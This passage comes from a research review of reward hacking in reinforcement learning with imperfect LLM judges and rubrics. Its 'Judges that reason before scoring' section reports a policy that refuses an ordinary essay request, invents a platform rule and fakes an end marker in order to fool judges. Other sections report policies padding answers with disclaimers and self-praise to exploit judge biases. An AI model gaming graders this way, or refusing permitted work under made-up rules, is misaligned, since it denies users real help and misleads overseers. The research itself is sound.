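A judge's precision is lower when more of the responses it grades are wrong, even if it accepts the same share of wrong answers. If a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and has a precision of 0.99, it accepts about 1% of wrong answers when half of the responses are correct, but nearly 9% when 90% are correct. When Huang and colleagues kept only the responses that a rule-based checker had rejected, which were mostly wrong, Qwen2.5-7B's average precision dropped to 0.84 and a smaller version's to 0.66. These were also the hardest cases, because the checker had already accepted the easy matches.

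Other judges vary widely. The judge mentioned earlier, with 33.6% false positives on MATH-500, leans heavily towards accepting. Gupta and Joshi also cite a mathematics reward model with the opposite fault, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. They report that single symbols or stock phrases that usually introduce reasoning fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. Yet Huang and colleagues tried their own worthless answers on Qwen2.5-72B and fooled it only about 1% of the time. The two studies used different tricks and instructions, which evidently matter as much as the choice of model.

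### Judges that apply a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues compared several rubric judges with the majority verdict of three frontier models on 1,000 medical and 1,000 scientific prompts. GPT-5 matched the majority on about 93% of criteria, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B matched it on 92%. GPT-4o-mini matched it on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones, and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 62% and 68%.

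Nearly all of the weakest judge's errors were false positives. On medical criteria, it wrongly gave credit in 37.1% of its judgments and wrongly withheld it in 1.0%. Because these figures are shares of all judgments, they are lower than the conditional error rates $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$. If the responses failed half of the criteria, for example, the judge would have accepted 74% of the failures. Under the same assumption, GPT-OSS-120B, which wrongly gave credit in 4.8% of all judgments, would have accepted 9.6% of the failures.

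The table gives the main results for each type of grader. The rates have different denominators, so the rows can't be ranked.

| Grader | Main error | Measured rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules matching mathematical answers | Rejects correct answers | 7–14% of correct answers | Huang and colleagues |
| Rules matching science answers | Rejects correct answers | 42–65% of correct answers | Huang and colleagues |
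| Unit tests under deliberate attack | Accepts wrong patches | 22–58% of tasks | Rajan |
| Unit tests in ordinary runs | Accepts wrong patches | 2–7% of accepted patches | Rajan |
| Unit tests on tasks models often fail | Rejects correct patches | At least 59% of tasks faulty | OpenAI |
| Lean, with model-written statements | Accepts unfaithful statements | 1–30% of translations | *Beyond Compilation* |
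| Judge with an answer key, MATH-500 | Accepts wrong answers | 34% of wrong answers | Gupta and Joshi |
| Rubric judges, best to worst | Credits unmet criteria | 4–37% of all judgments | Mahmoud and colleagues |

Checkers are therefore closest to exact in mathematics, where rule-based checkers accept very few wrong answers. This matters because wrongly accepted answers are the errors that a policy can exploit. But a good judge with an answer key accepts almost as few wrong answers on ordinary responses, and tests for large coding tasks are far from exact. Coding ability has improved enormously under such tests, so imprecise rewards alone can't stop a trained behaviour from becoming strong.

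### Errors that move and errors that judges share

An audit on fixed responses can go out of date as the policy improves, even if the grader's error rates never change. For example, if a checker accepts 93% of correct answers and no wrong ones, about 7% of the answers it rejects are correct when the policy is right half the time, but 57% are correct when the policy is right 95% of the time later in training. This may partly explain why 38.5% of the responses in one collection of 226,000 rejections were actually correct, a result that Gupta and Joshi cite.

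The error rates usually change with the model being graded, too. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers had lower recall on stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without an answer key that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17% of a stronger model's. The judges of olympiad solutions held up better on newer models, but they had the easier task of choosing between a correct solution and an incorrect one.

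*Beyond Compilation* gives an example of a judge falling behind the models it grades. GPT-5.2 graded Lean translations by two models released after it and rejected 54. A review that the researchers had validated against human labels found real translation errors in only four of the 54.

Using several judges is only a limited remedy because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. By the earlier formula for averaging correlated errors, this implies a correlation of about 0.44 between any two judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would carry only as much information as 2.3 independent ones. Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the loss caused by the correlation.

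Similarly, Mahmoud and colleagues found that their judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B. For example, both gave credit when a response met only one part of a two-part criterion or implied something it should have stated.

Shared errors are a problem for audits as well as training. Developers often measure a cheap judge against a panel of better ones, and any mistake the cheap judge shares with the panel counts as correct. If all of them wrongly rated confident answers as honest, agreement would be high and the audit would not reveal the error.

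Gupta and Joshi report that when a rule-based checker misgrades one response to a problem, it is more likely to misgrade others to the same problem, with a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight responses. If the checker rejects every correct response in a group, training on that group is wasted, but the policy doesn't learn anything false.

### When there is no answer key

These audits relied on known answers, human-written fixes and stronger models, and values often have no equivalent. Whether a false statement is a lie or a mistake depends on what the policy believed, and a judge may be given identical text in both cases. When judging caution, two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

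A program can check some parts of a value against an answer key. For example, if a coding model reports that it ran the tests, a program can check that claim against the log. But the program can't check whether the rest of the report describes the work fairly, as Greenblatt's "additive approach" example shows.

Running code does not always settle whether it is correct. By running patches, Rajan found that 169 behaved differently from the human fix on a case described in the issue, but deciding which differences made a patch wrong took judgment. Two models applied the same rubric to the same evidence and agreed on 79% of the patches. One called 60 wrong and the other 88. No person labelled the cases, so nobody knows which count was closer to the truth. People had trouble with similar questions in OpenAI's review of SWE-Bench Pro. Engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks to be broken, compared with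 27.4% in a review by AI agents where a researcher made the final call.

For rubrics, the most useful comparison is between judges and human experts. Mahmoud and colleagues scored judges against about 3,200 expert labels in medicine and as many in science, using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to passes and failures. The three panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The paper notes that this is within the range of agreement between human graders on two professional benchmarks, HealthBench and PRBench. GPT-4o-mini scored only a few points lower, with 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, although it had disagreed with the panel much more often than GPT-OSS-120B did. The two comparisons used different rubrics and responses, but the human labels separate good judges from mediocre ones less well than the panel does.

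Once a judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, further agreement is hard to interpret. Suppose that two graders answer yes-or-no questions, are each right with probability $q$, and make their mistakes independently. They agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2,$$

which is 80% when $q$ is about 0.89. A perfect judge would agree with either of them only 89% of the time, while a judge that copied every mistake one of them made would agree with that person 100% of the time. Choosing judges by their agreement with people can therefore favour a judge that has learned human biases over one that is more often right. This is the 2022 argument about human graders again, applied to choosing the judge instead of training the policy.

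Medicine and science are also relatively favourable cases, because many of the criteria concern whether a response contains a particular piece of information. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test criteria for honesty, fairness or corrigibility, so their scores can't be assumed to apply to those. People probably agree less on such criteria, both with each other and with model judges.

Some of that disagreement would be carelessness or confusion, which more labels and clearer instructions can reduce. The rest would come from people who understand the question and want different things. If 60% of labellers think a model should warn a user about a legal but dangerous hobby and 40% find the warning patronizing, a judge trained on the majority's answer can reproduce it every time, but the judge is accurate only if the developer counts that answer as correct.

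## Whether a stronger judge is enough

If weak judges make values brittle, stronger judges should help, and researchers can test this by changing only the judge. In the experiments so far, a stronger judge usually delays exploitation and limits how far it goes. But it cannot make up for criteria missing from the rubric, and in one study a policy trained with judges that reasoned carefully learned a trick that also fooled larger models.

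### A weak and a strong judge on the same rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies against two of the rubric judges they had audited, the weak GPT-4o-mini and the strong GPT-OSS-120B. The main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model. It trained on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The four runs differed only in subject and judge. Every 25 steps, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policy's responses against the same rubrics, but their grades did not affect training.

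The main measure looks at what the policy has just learned. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge credits it now but did not 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}.$$

One approving panel model is enough to clear a credit, so the rate probably understates how many new credits were wrong.

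| Subject | Weak judge, first to last check | Strong judge, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

Late in training, about two thirds of the medical policy's apparent progress under the weak judge was false. The weak judge's score kept rising while the panel's levelled off. When the policy was trained under the strong judge, that judge's score stayed close to the panel's, and the exploitation rate did not trend upward. Medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge at nearly the same rate as the smaller one.

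The difference also appeared on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. Under the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7%. Under the strong judge, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that. This fits the modest version of the argument about noisy judges, which is that a better judge helps by letting developers train for longer.

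A developer without a panel can still estimate when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how likely the policy was to write the same responses without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the policy learns to respond without the rubric as it does with it. Within each run, the likelihood had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and under the weak judge the two peaked at about the same time.

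Each configuration ran only once, and the panel might share some of the training judges' mistakes. Testing on mathematics problems avoids relying on a panel because the answers are known. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. Eight judges, the largest with 8 billion parameters, graded the solutions without seeing the correct answers.

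The most accurate judge, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at first and 47% late in training. With a Qwen judge of 1.5 billion parameters, the share rose from 45% to 99%. The policy's accuracy on new problems stayed at 33% with the larger judge and fell to 9% with the smaller one. Some of the accepted mistakes were easy to miss. In one solution, every step was right until the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

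None of the 12 pairings of judge and policy produced a detectable gain in accuracy on new problems. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy improved by about five points, though the smaller one still showed no clear gain. In these short runs, the best judge prevented harm but did not measurably improve accuracy. A judge's size also did not reliably predict its strength. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each from a different model family, ended up accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of the smaller policy's wrong answers.

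### What an accurate judge still rewards

Mahmoud and colleagues then looked for harm that judge error could not explain. They took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and had the three panel models compare its responses with those of the original model on 500 prompts. With the rubrics in hand, the panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same models preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the responses from 1 to 7:

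| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The same models did the grading both times, so the reversal points to a specification gap in the rubrics. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a warning or a formatting style, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of penalty criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, had the largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Responses also became nearly three times as long.

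A small invented example shows why this happens even with a perfect judge. Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria. Nine ask for particular facts, and the tenth asks that the response contain no errors. The policy is considering an extra sentence that has a 30% chance of supplying a missing fact and a 10% chance of introducing the first error. Adding it changes the expected reward by

$$\frac{0.3 - 0.1}{10} = +0.02,$$

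so training favours longer responses. Once the response contains an error, the tenth criterion is lost and further errors cost nothing.

The stronger judge still reduced the loss in overall quality. The drop in the overall rating for medicine was less than half what it was with the weak judge, and the drop for science fell from 1.65 points to 0.31. But even the science policy trained with the stronger judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model when the graders had no rubric.

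The 78.4% figure depends partly on what the graders valued. They were told to count false claims and mark down padding, and a reader who wants an exhaustive answer might choose differently. The fall in factual correctness is harder to explain by the graders' preferences.

The evidence that presence criteria caused the decline is also only correlational. On HealthBench prompts, whose rubrics give 22.5% of the weight to penalties, the overall rating fell by just 0.24. But the policy had trained on the original, unbalanced rubrics in both cases, so the HealthBench rubrics can help explain why graders with and without them agreed more often, but not why the responses worsened less. A proper test would be to train a second policy on reweighted rubrics, which Mahmoud and colleagues suggest as a next step.

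### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a different way to strengthen a judge. They used GPT-OSS-120B as a stand-in for the true reward, much as Gao and colleagues had used their gold model. It gave each response to a general request a score from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others had been trained to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, and wrote out their own before scoring. The researchers then trained three policies against the judges for up to 1,200 steps.

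Policies exploited every judge that scored immediately, including the largest, which had 14 billion parameters. Larger judges delayed the exploitation and raised the peak of the true score (as measured by GPT-OSS-120B), but the true score still fell afterwards. Neither a KL penalty nor giving the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric written by GPT-OSS-120B prevented this, although the rubric raised the judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

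With the reasoning judges, GPT-OSS-120B's scores kept rising, and they rose sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers read the responses, they found that the policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B was getting high scores with a trick. When a user asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, saying that the platform did not allow it to write essays. It then added a false end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. It used this strategy consistently across the 100 examples that the researchers inspected. GPT-OSS-120B still gave high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn it about the trick.

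The trick also worked on another judge. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with a baseline's, the policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. A second policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts using a similar trick.

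A judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed test set was a poor guide to how GPT-OSS-120B would score the policies trained with that judge. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with GPT-OSS-120B slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning did (85.9 against 87.8), yet its policies earned far higher scores from GPT-OSS-120B. Training the judge to imitate a larger model's reasoning seems to have mattered more. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, policies fooled those judges but not GPT-OSS-120B. One plausible explanation is that a judge that copies a larger model's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so responses that fool the judge also fool the larger model.

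If the researchers had looked only at scores, they would have reported a success. Their result also matters for values because the policy learned to lie about its rules while training on ordinary requests. Nobody tested whether it became more dishonest in other situations. The two Qwen policies did not do as well on Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so current judges might catch this particular trick.

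### How soon a policy finds a known bias

Most judges have several biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by adding a known bias to the reward. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B graded each response against a rubric, and a second copy added 0.5 to the reward if the response contained a chosen feature. The feature was either particular words, good wishes to the user, self-praise or a particular format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on a medical dataset and on a dataset of detailed instructions, for eight runs in total.

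The policy exploited the bias in six runs. It never did so for good wishes in the instruction dataset or for the format in the medical one, perhaps because those features were too rare there. In the other runs, the time it took varied widely:

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Good wishes | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
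| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instructions | Particular format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common a feature was in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps. For example, if 20% of good responses and 32% of bad ones contained self-praise, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.47, and the ratio 0.53. Within each dataset, the policy exploited features with higher ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with good work when the two often occur together, whereas the reward for doing the task well works against a feature that mostly accompanies bad work. The odds ratio therefore adds information missing from exposure, the measure Lyu and colleagues used to predict exploits, which counts how often a pattern earns reward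 but not what else is in the response.

The policy that learned to praise itself started doing so late in training, yet it scored the lowest of the medical runs on HealthBench, at 36.1%. The policy trained on medical prompts without an added bias scored 47.4%, up from 42.8% before training. Self-praise also did the most harm on the instruction-following benchmark. A developer who tested a judge with a 400-step trial run would probably have missed the worst of the biases.

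Reading the responses can reveal such a bias. The researchers built an agent that had access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. In four of the six runs, its best version estimated the start of exploitation within the researchers' own range. In the other two, it missed the range by five or six steps. But these biases had obvious surface signs, and real ones may be subtler.

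The same judge graded the rubric in all eight runs, so its general strength can't explain the differences between them. A stronger judge helps with a particular bias only if it has less of that bias.

### Dropping criteria at random

Developers often use a weak judge because grading every response with a strong one costs too much. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the weak judge and changed the reward. At each training step, their method removes a random 30% to 50% of a prompt's criteria and computes the score from the rest. It scores all the responses in a group on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. The next time the prompt comes up, the method makes a new random selection.

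They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded responses to prompts from other benchmarks. Without dropout, the score Sonnet gave the largest model trained on medical rubrics peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%.

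Dropout left the peak scores about the same but reduced the decline that followed. With half the criteria dropped, the largest policy's average score between steps 400 and 600 was 30.1% in medicine and 57.4% in science, compared with 28.2% and 50.4% without dropout. The science policy still fell from its peak, but by 16.4 points instead of 21.5. Dropping 60% of the criteria made the medical policy slightly worse than dropping none.

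To see why this might work, let $t_k$ be the amount that criterion $k$ contributes to a response's lead over its group. If each criterion has an independent chance $f$ of removal, the lead has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k t_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k t_k^2.$$

Suppose two responses each lead by 4 points. One gains all 4 on a single criterion, and the other gains 1 on each of four criteria. With $f = 0.5$, both have an average lead of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion therefore gives a less consistent signal than a response that is better in many ways. The average still favours the shortcut as much as before, though, which may be why the scores kept falling. Yang and colleagues offer the variance argument as an intuition and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

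Many rubrics have several criteria that reward the same thing. If three criteria all reward a tidy layout, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only one time in eight, while dropping them as a block removes all three half the time. In training, block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout at every model size in both subjects.

The medical gains are less certain than the science gains. The largest medical gain, 3.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter policy, came from a run that scored 26.2%. A second run with the same settings scored 23.1%, about the same as the policy without dropout. Nearly every other result comes from a single run, so differences of two or three points could be chance. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing, especially since dropping 30% of the criteria led to a gain of 6.4 points.

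Ackermann and colleagues also found that gradient regularization during training could make up for a weaker judge. This method discourages the policy from settling where small changes to its parameters would sharply change the objective. On school mathematics, a policy trained this way against a weaker judge matched one trained without it against a stronger judge.

### Repairing the rubric

Dropout does nothing about requirements missing from the rubric. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for these before training begins. One model writes a response that satisfies every criterion but is bad in some way, a second confirms the fault, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. In one example, a user asks for the capital of France, and the response names Paris but places it in Asia, which would get full marks from a rubric that checks only the city's name.

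GPT-4.1-mini picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time with the repaired rubrics, up from 70.1% with the originals. The rubrics barely grew, so the gain came mainly from better criteria. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics also did best on 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of writing rubrics. But the grader in those comparisons was GPT-4.1, the model that Liu and colleagues' policies fooled.

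Another approach is to count unnecessary and false content directly. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) combines recall (how much of the required content a response covers) with precision (how much of what it contains is both necessary and correct). With equal weight on each, the reward is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. A short answer with a recall of 0.4 and a precision of 0.9 scores 0.55, and a long one with a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.4 scores 0.48. A rubric that measured only coverage would prefer the long one.

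This still needs a judge that can tell what a response contains. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a test in which researchers delete the passage that should have earned a credit and grade the response again. The judge sometimes gives the credit anyway. Correcting this mistake can turn a response's advantage from positive to negative, so a single mistaken credit can cause training to reinforce a response it would otherwise discourage.

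### Why the gap may be wider for values

None of these experiments trained a policy on a rubric for honesty, fairness or corrigibility. We can therefore only infer whether such rubrics leave out more than medical ones, but there are reasons to expect that they do.

Much of what makes a medical answer good is content that an expert can list. Honesty and caution mostly require avoiding things, such as false confidence or misleading emphasis, and nobody can list every way to mislead. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, satisfaction of criteria that prohibited something, such as inventing eligibility rules, fell from 59.4% to 53.0% during training. A developer could write a rubric made up mostly of prohibitions, but a policy can satisfy most of them by refusing to answer. Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that judges can reward even a baseless refusal.

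Value criteria also tend to be more general. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes a constitution, whose principles apply to every prompt, from a rubric written for one prompt. "Be honest" does not specify whether a report may leave a failed test until its last line, so someone has to work that out for each case and can get it wrong. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) gives a simple example of such a mistake, a rubric that rewards beginner vocabulary lists because it is based on a literal reading of the request "improve my Spanish". A general criterion also means that one shortcut, such as a routine disclaimer, can earn reward on every prompt.

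The gap may also be harder to notice than in medicine, where graders without a rubric could see that the trained policy made more false claims. A lie can read exactly like an honest mistake, so a better model might not detect it by checking the response again.

Generality could also be an advantage. "Do not mislead the user" covers cases that no list would include, provided the judge understands it. And if training selects a character, as Marks and colleagues argue, that character's honesty could cover what the rubric leaves out. To help decide between these possibilities, researchers could train two policies with the same judge and prompts, one on a general principle of honesty and one on a detailed list of honest behaviours. They could then test both on kinds of deception that the list leaves out.

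## Whether exact rewards are what make capabilities generalize

The claim that values generalize worse because judges are inexact depends on the claim that skills generalize well because checkers are exact. This second claim is true only if skills learned from checkers carry over to new kinds of task, and carry over less when the reward is less exact. The evidence that they carry over is mixed. The evidence that exactness is the reason is weak, and some models have even improved at mathematics when the rewards were random.

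### How far checker-trained skills carry

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on general reasoning. They then tested all three on 16 benchmarks, counting medicine, law, finance and fact-checking as general reasoning.

The copy trained on mathematics also gained 1.7 points on code but lost 1.9 points on general reasoning. The copy trained on code gained 4.2 points on code, stayed about level on mathematics and lost 4.0 points on general reasoning. The third copy, trained on general reasoning, lost 3.1 points in that area and gained 1.2 on mathematics.

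Hu and colleagues think that skills carry over between areas that share a pattern of reasoning, such as the fixed logical steps of mathematics and code. The exactness of the reward can't explain these results, because the mathematics copy had the same training whether it was tested on code or law.

They also compared 14 released models with the models they were trained from. On average, reinforcement learning raised scores by 3.6 points in the areas a model had trained on and lowered them by 1.5 points elsewhere. But the changes elsewhere ranged from a loss of 27.9 points to a gain of 46.3, so the average is a poor predictor for any one model. All 14 had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

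Reinforcement learning seems to generalize better than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written solutions. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (January 2025) makes this claim in its title, and Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, cites a study by Huan and colleagues that also found better transfer from reinforcement learning. But besides giving different feedback, reinforcement learning trains the model on its own responses instead of someone else's. Training against a model judge has the same advantage, so these comparisons can't show that exact rewards cause the better transfer.

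Lyu's own experiment suggests that some apparent transfer is only a change in how models present their answers. Lyu gave multiple-choice questions on subjects other than mathematics to four released 7-billion-parameter models, all trained on mathematics with verifiable rewards, and to their base models. Lyu then scored the same responses in two ways. The average gain from training was 22.5 points when the scoring programs were copied from public evaluation code, but 4.0 points when the program accepted a clearly stated answer anywhere in the response.

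The other 82% of the gain came from where the models put their answers. The base models often wrote phrases like "the correct answer is B" in the text, whereas the trained models more often put the letter in a box, where most of the programs looked first. When language models read the responses instead, format accounted for 77% of the gain. Lyu chose which programs to use on which benchmarks, so these percentages don't apply directly to published results. They also may not apply to larger models. For a model with 32 billion parameters and a different training recipe, format explained only about 2% of the gain, with an uncertainty range of −18.5% to 19.9%.

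Skills trained with exact checkers carry over to some extent, most clearly between mathematics and code. In other subjects, the gains are small or uncertain for small models and may be larger for bigger ones.

### Training on coin tosses

If a skill improves because rewards are exact, replacing them with noise should stop the improvement. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. They trained it for 300 steps with GRPO, varying only what earned a reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the MATH-500 problems.

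| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The second reward is more accurate than it sounds. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which, at the start of training, the most common answer was right for only 37% of problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Wrong responses usually disagree with each other, so when the most common answer is wrong, few responses match it and most correctly go unrewarded.

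The success of the coin-toss reward is harder to explain. With it, Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained much less on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions were written after the model's training data was collected. Correct rewards clearly raised its score more than the other rewards, which changed it by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to work through problems by writing Python code, which it couldn't run. Before this training, it wrote code in about 65% of its responses, and those were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in about 90% or more of its responses.

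A short calculation shows how much this could explain. If the accuracy of each kind of response stayed the same, raising the share with code from 65% to 90% would raise the overall score from 49.4% to

$$0.9 \times 60.9 + 0.1 \times 28.0 = 57.6\%.$$

That is a gain of about 8 points, and even writing code every time would give only 11.5 points, so the remaining 10 points or more need another explanation.

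The reported starting score may have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued in a 2025 essay that several papers on reinforcement learning had understated how good their base models were. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper, puts the disputed baseline at 64.3% instead of 49.4%. From that baseline, random rewards would have raised the score by 6.5 points and correct rewards by 14.2. The higher baseline may depend on a different prompt, which could also have raised the scores after training, so these gains are only rough. But they suggest that some of the original improvement came from learning to respond well to one particular prompt.

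### Three explanations and a fourth

A random reward is as likely to raise the probability of a given response as to lower it. These effects should cancel over many updates, so a consistent improvement must come from another source, and researchers have proposed three possibilities.

The first is clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much one update can change the probability of a token. Suppose the limit is a 20% increase. A token with a probability of 0.5 can then gain 0.1, but one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues argue that this asymmetry strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. If they are right, the model learns nothing from the random reward itself, and the result depends on whether its existing habits are useful. Qwen already tended to write code, which happened to help. A model without a useful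 habit would need a reward that provides information about which responses are better.

The second explanation is contamination, meaning the model saw the test problems in pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains from random rewards with Qwen2.5-Math-7B but found that random rewards had little or negative effect on a Llama model. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60%, compared with 3.8% for the Llama model. On a benchmark the models could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. On this account, random rewards mainly help the model recall memorized answers, so comparing their 21.4-point gain with the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards greatly understates how much the model learns from correct rewards.

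Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that neither clipping nor contamination fully explains the gains from random rewards. They calculated an upper limit on the effect of clipping and concluded that this effect was too small to provide a useful learning signal. Clipping made the policy's responses less varied, but that alone did not make them more accurate. They also found that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of the Qwen-Math models can't explain.

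They attribute this to the strength of the starting model. A strong model gives few wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes and do less damage. With 16 responses, a coin toss rewards one wrong response on average if 14 are right, but six if only four are right. If so, accurate rewards would matter most for models that are still weak at a task.

The newest experiments suggest that a model's current accuracy isn't enough to explain the difference either. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used versions of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, saved at different points in its training. They tested these versions on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorized. Early in pretraining, even correct rewards barely helped. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones did little. Random rewards began to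 produce large gains when the model entered mid-training, a stage that uses carefully selected data with more examples of specific tasks.

To separate the effect of the model from the effect of response quality, one experiment used two versions of the model, one from the end of pretraining and one from just after mid-training began. Both were trained on the same responses with the same random rewards. When trained on responses written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When trained on responses written by the later version, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points respectively. A small amount of mid-training therefore increased how much the model improved from identical feedback.

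The best runs produced much larger gains than the average. One raised the later version's score from 13.5% to 80.0%. But picking the best of 16 runs requires an answer key, so that score can't be credited entirely to training without correct answers.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens, leaving only an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and format the answer in a certain way. The best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they replaced the instruction too, scores stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Because the random tokens gave the model no questions to solve, part of the gain to 68.5% may have come from learning to follow the formatting instruction, much as in Lyu's results.

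Researchers have not settled which explanation is right, and more than one could be. If contamination is the explanation, correct rewards teach more than the MATH-500 results suggest. The other explanations imply that, at least in short training runs, much of the improvement comes from abilities the model already had.

### How much error training tolerates

Most developers use graders that are right most of the time, so their problem is milder than a coin toss. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) measured how much grading error training could tolerate on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. They graded programs with unit tests and, with a chosen probability, reversed every test result for a whole group of responses. They made this random choice again each time a problem came up, so the policy had no persistent error to exploit.

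With accurate tests, Qwen3-8B's score rose from about 0.49 to 0.89, where 1 means passing every test. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the final score by less than one percentage point, reversing 30% lowered it by about two, and reversing 40% lowered it substantially. These estimates are uncertain because there were only 90 test problems and a few runs per setting. With 20% reversed, for example, the true difference could be anywhere from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

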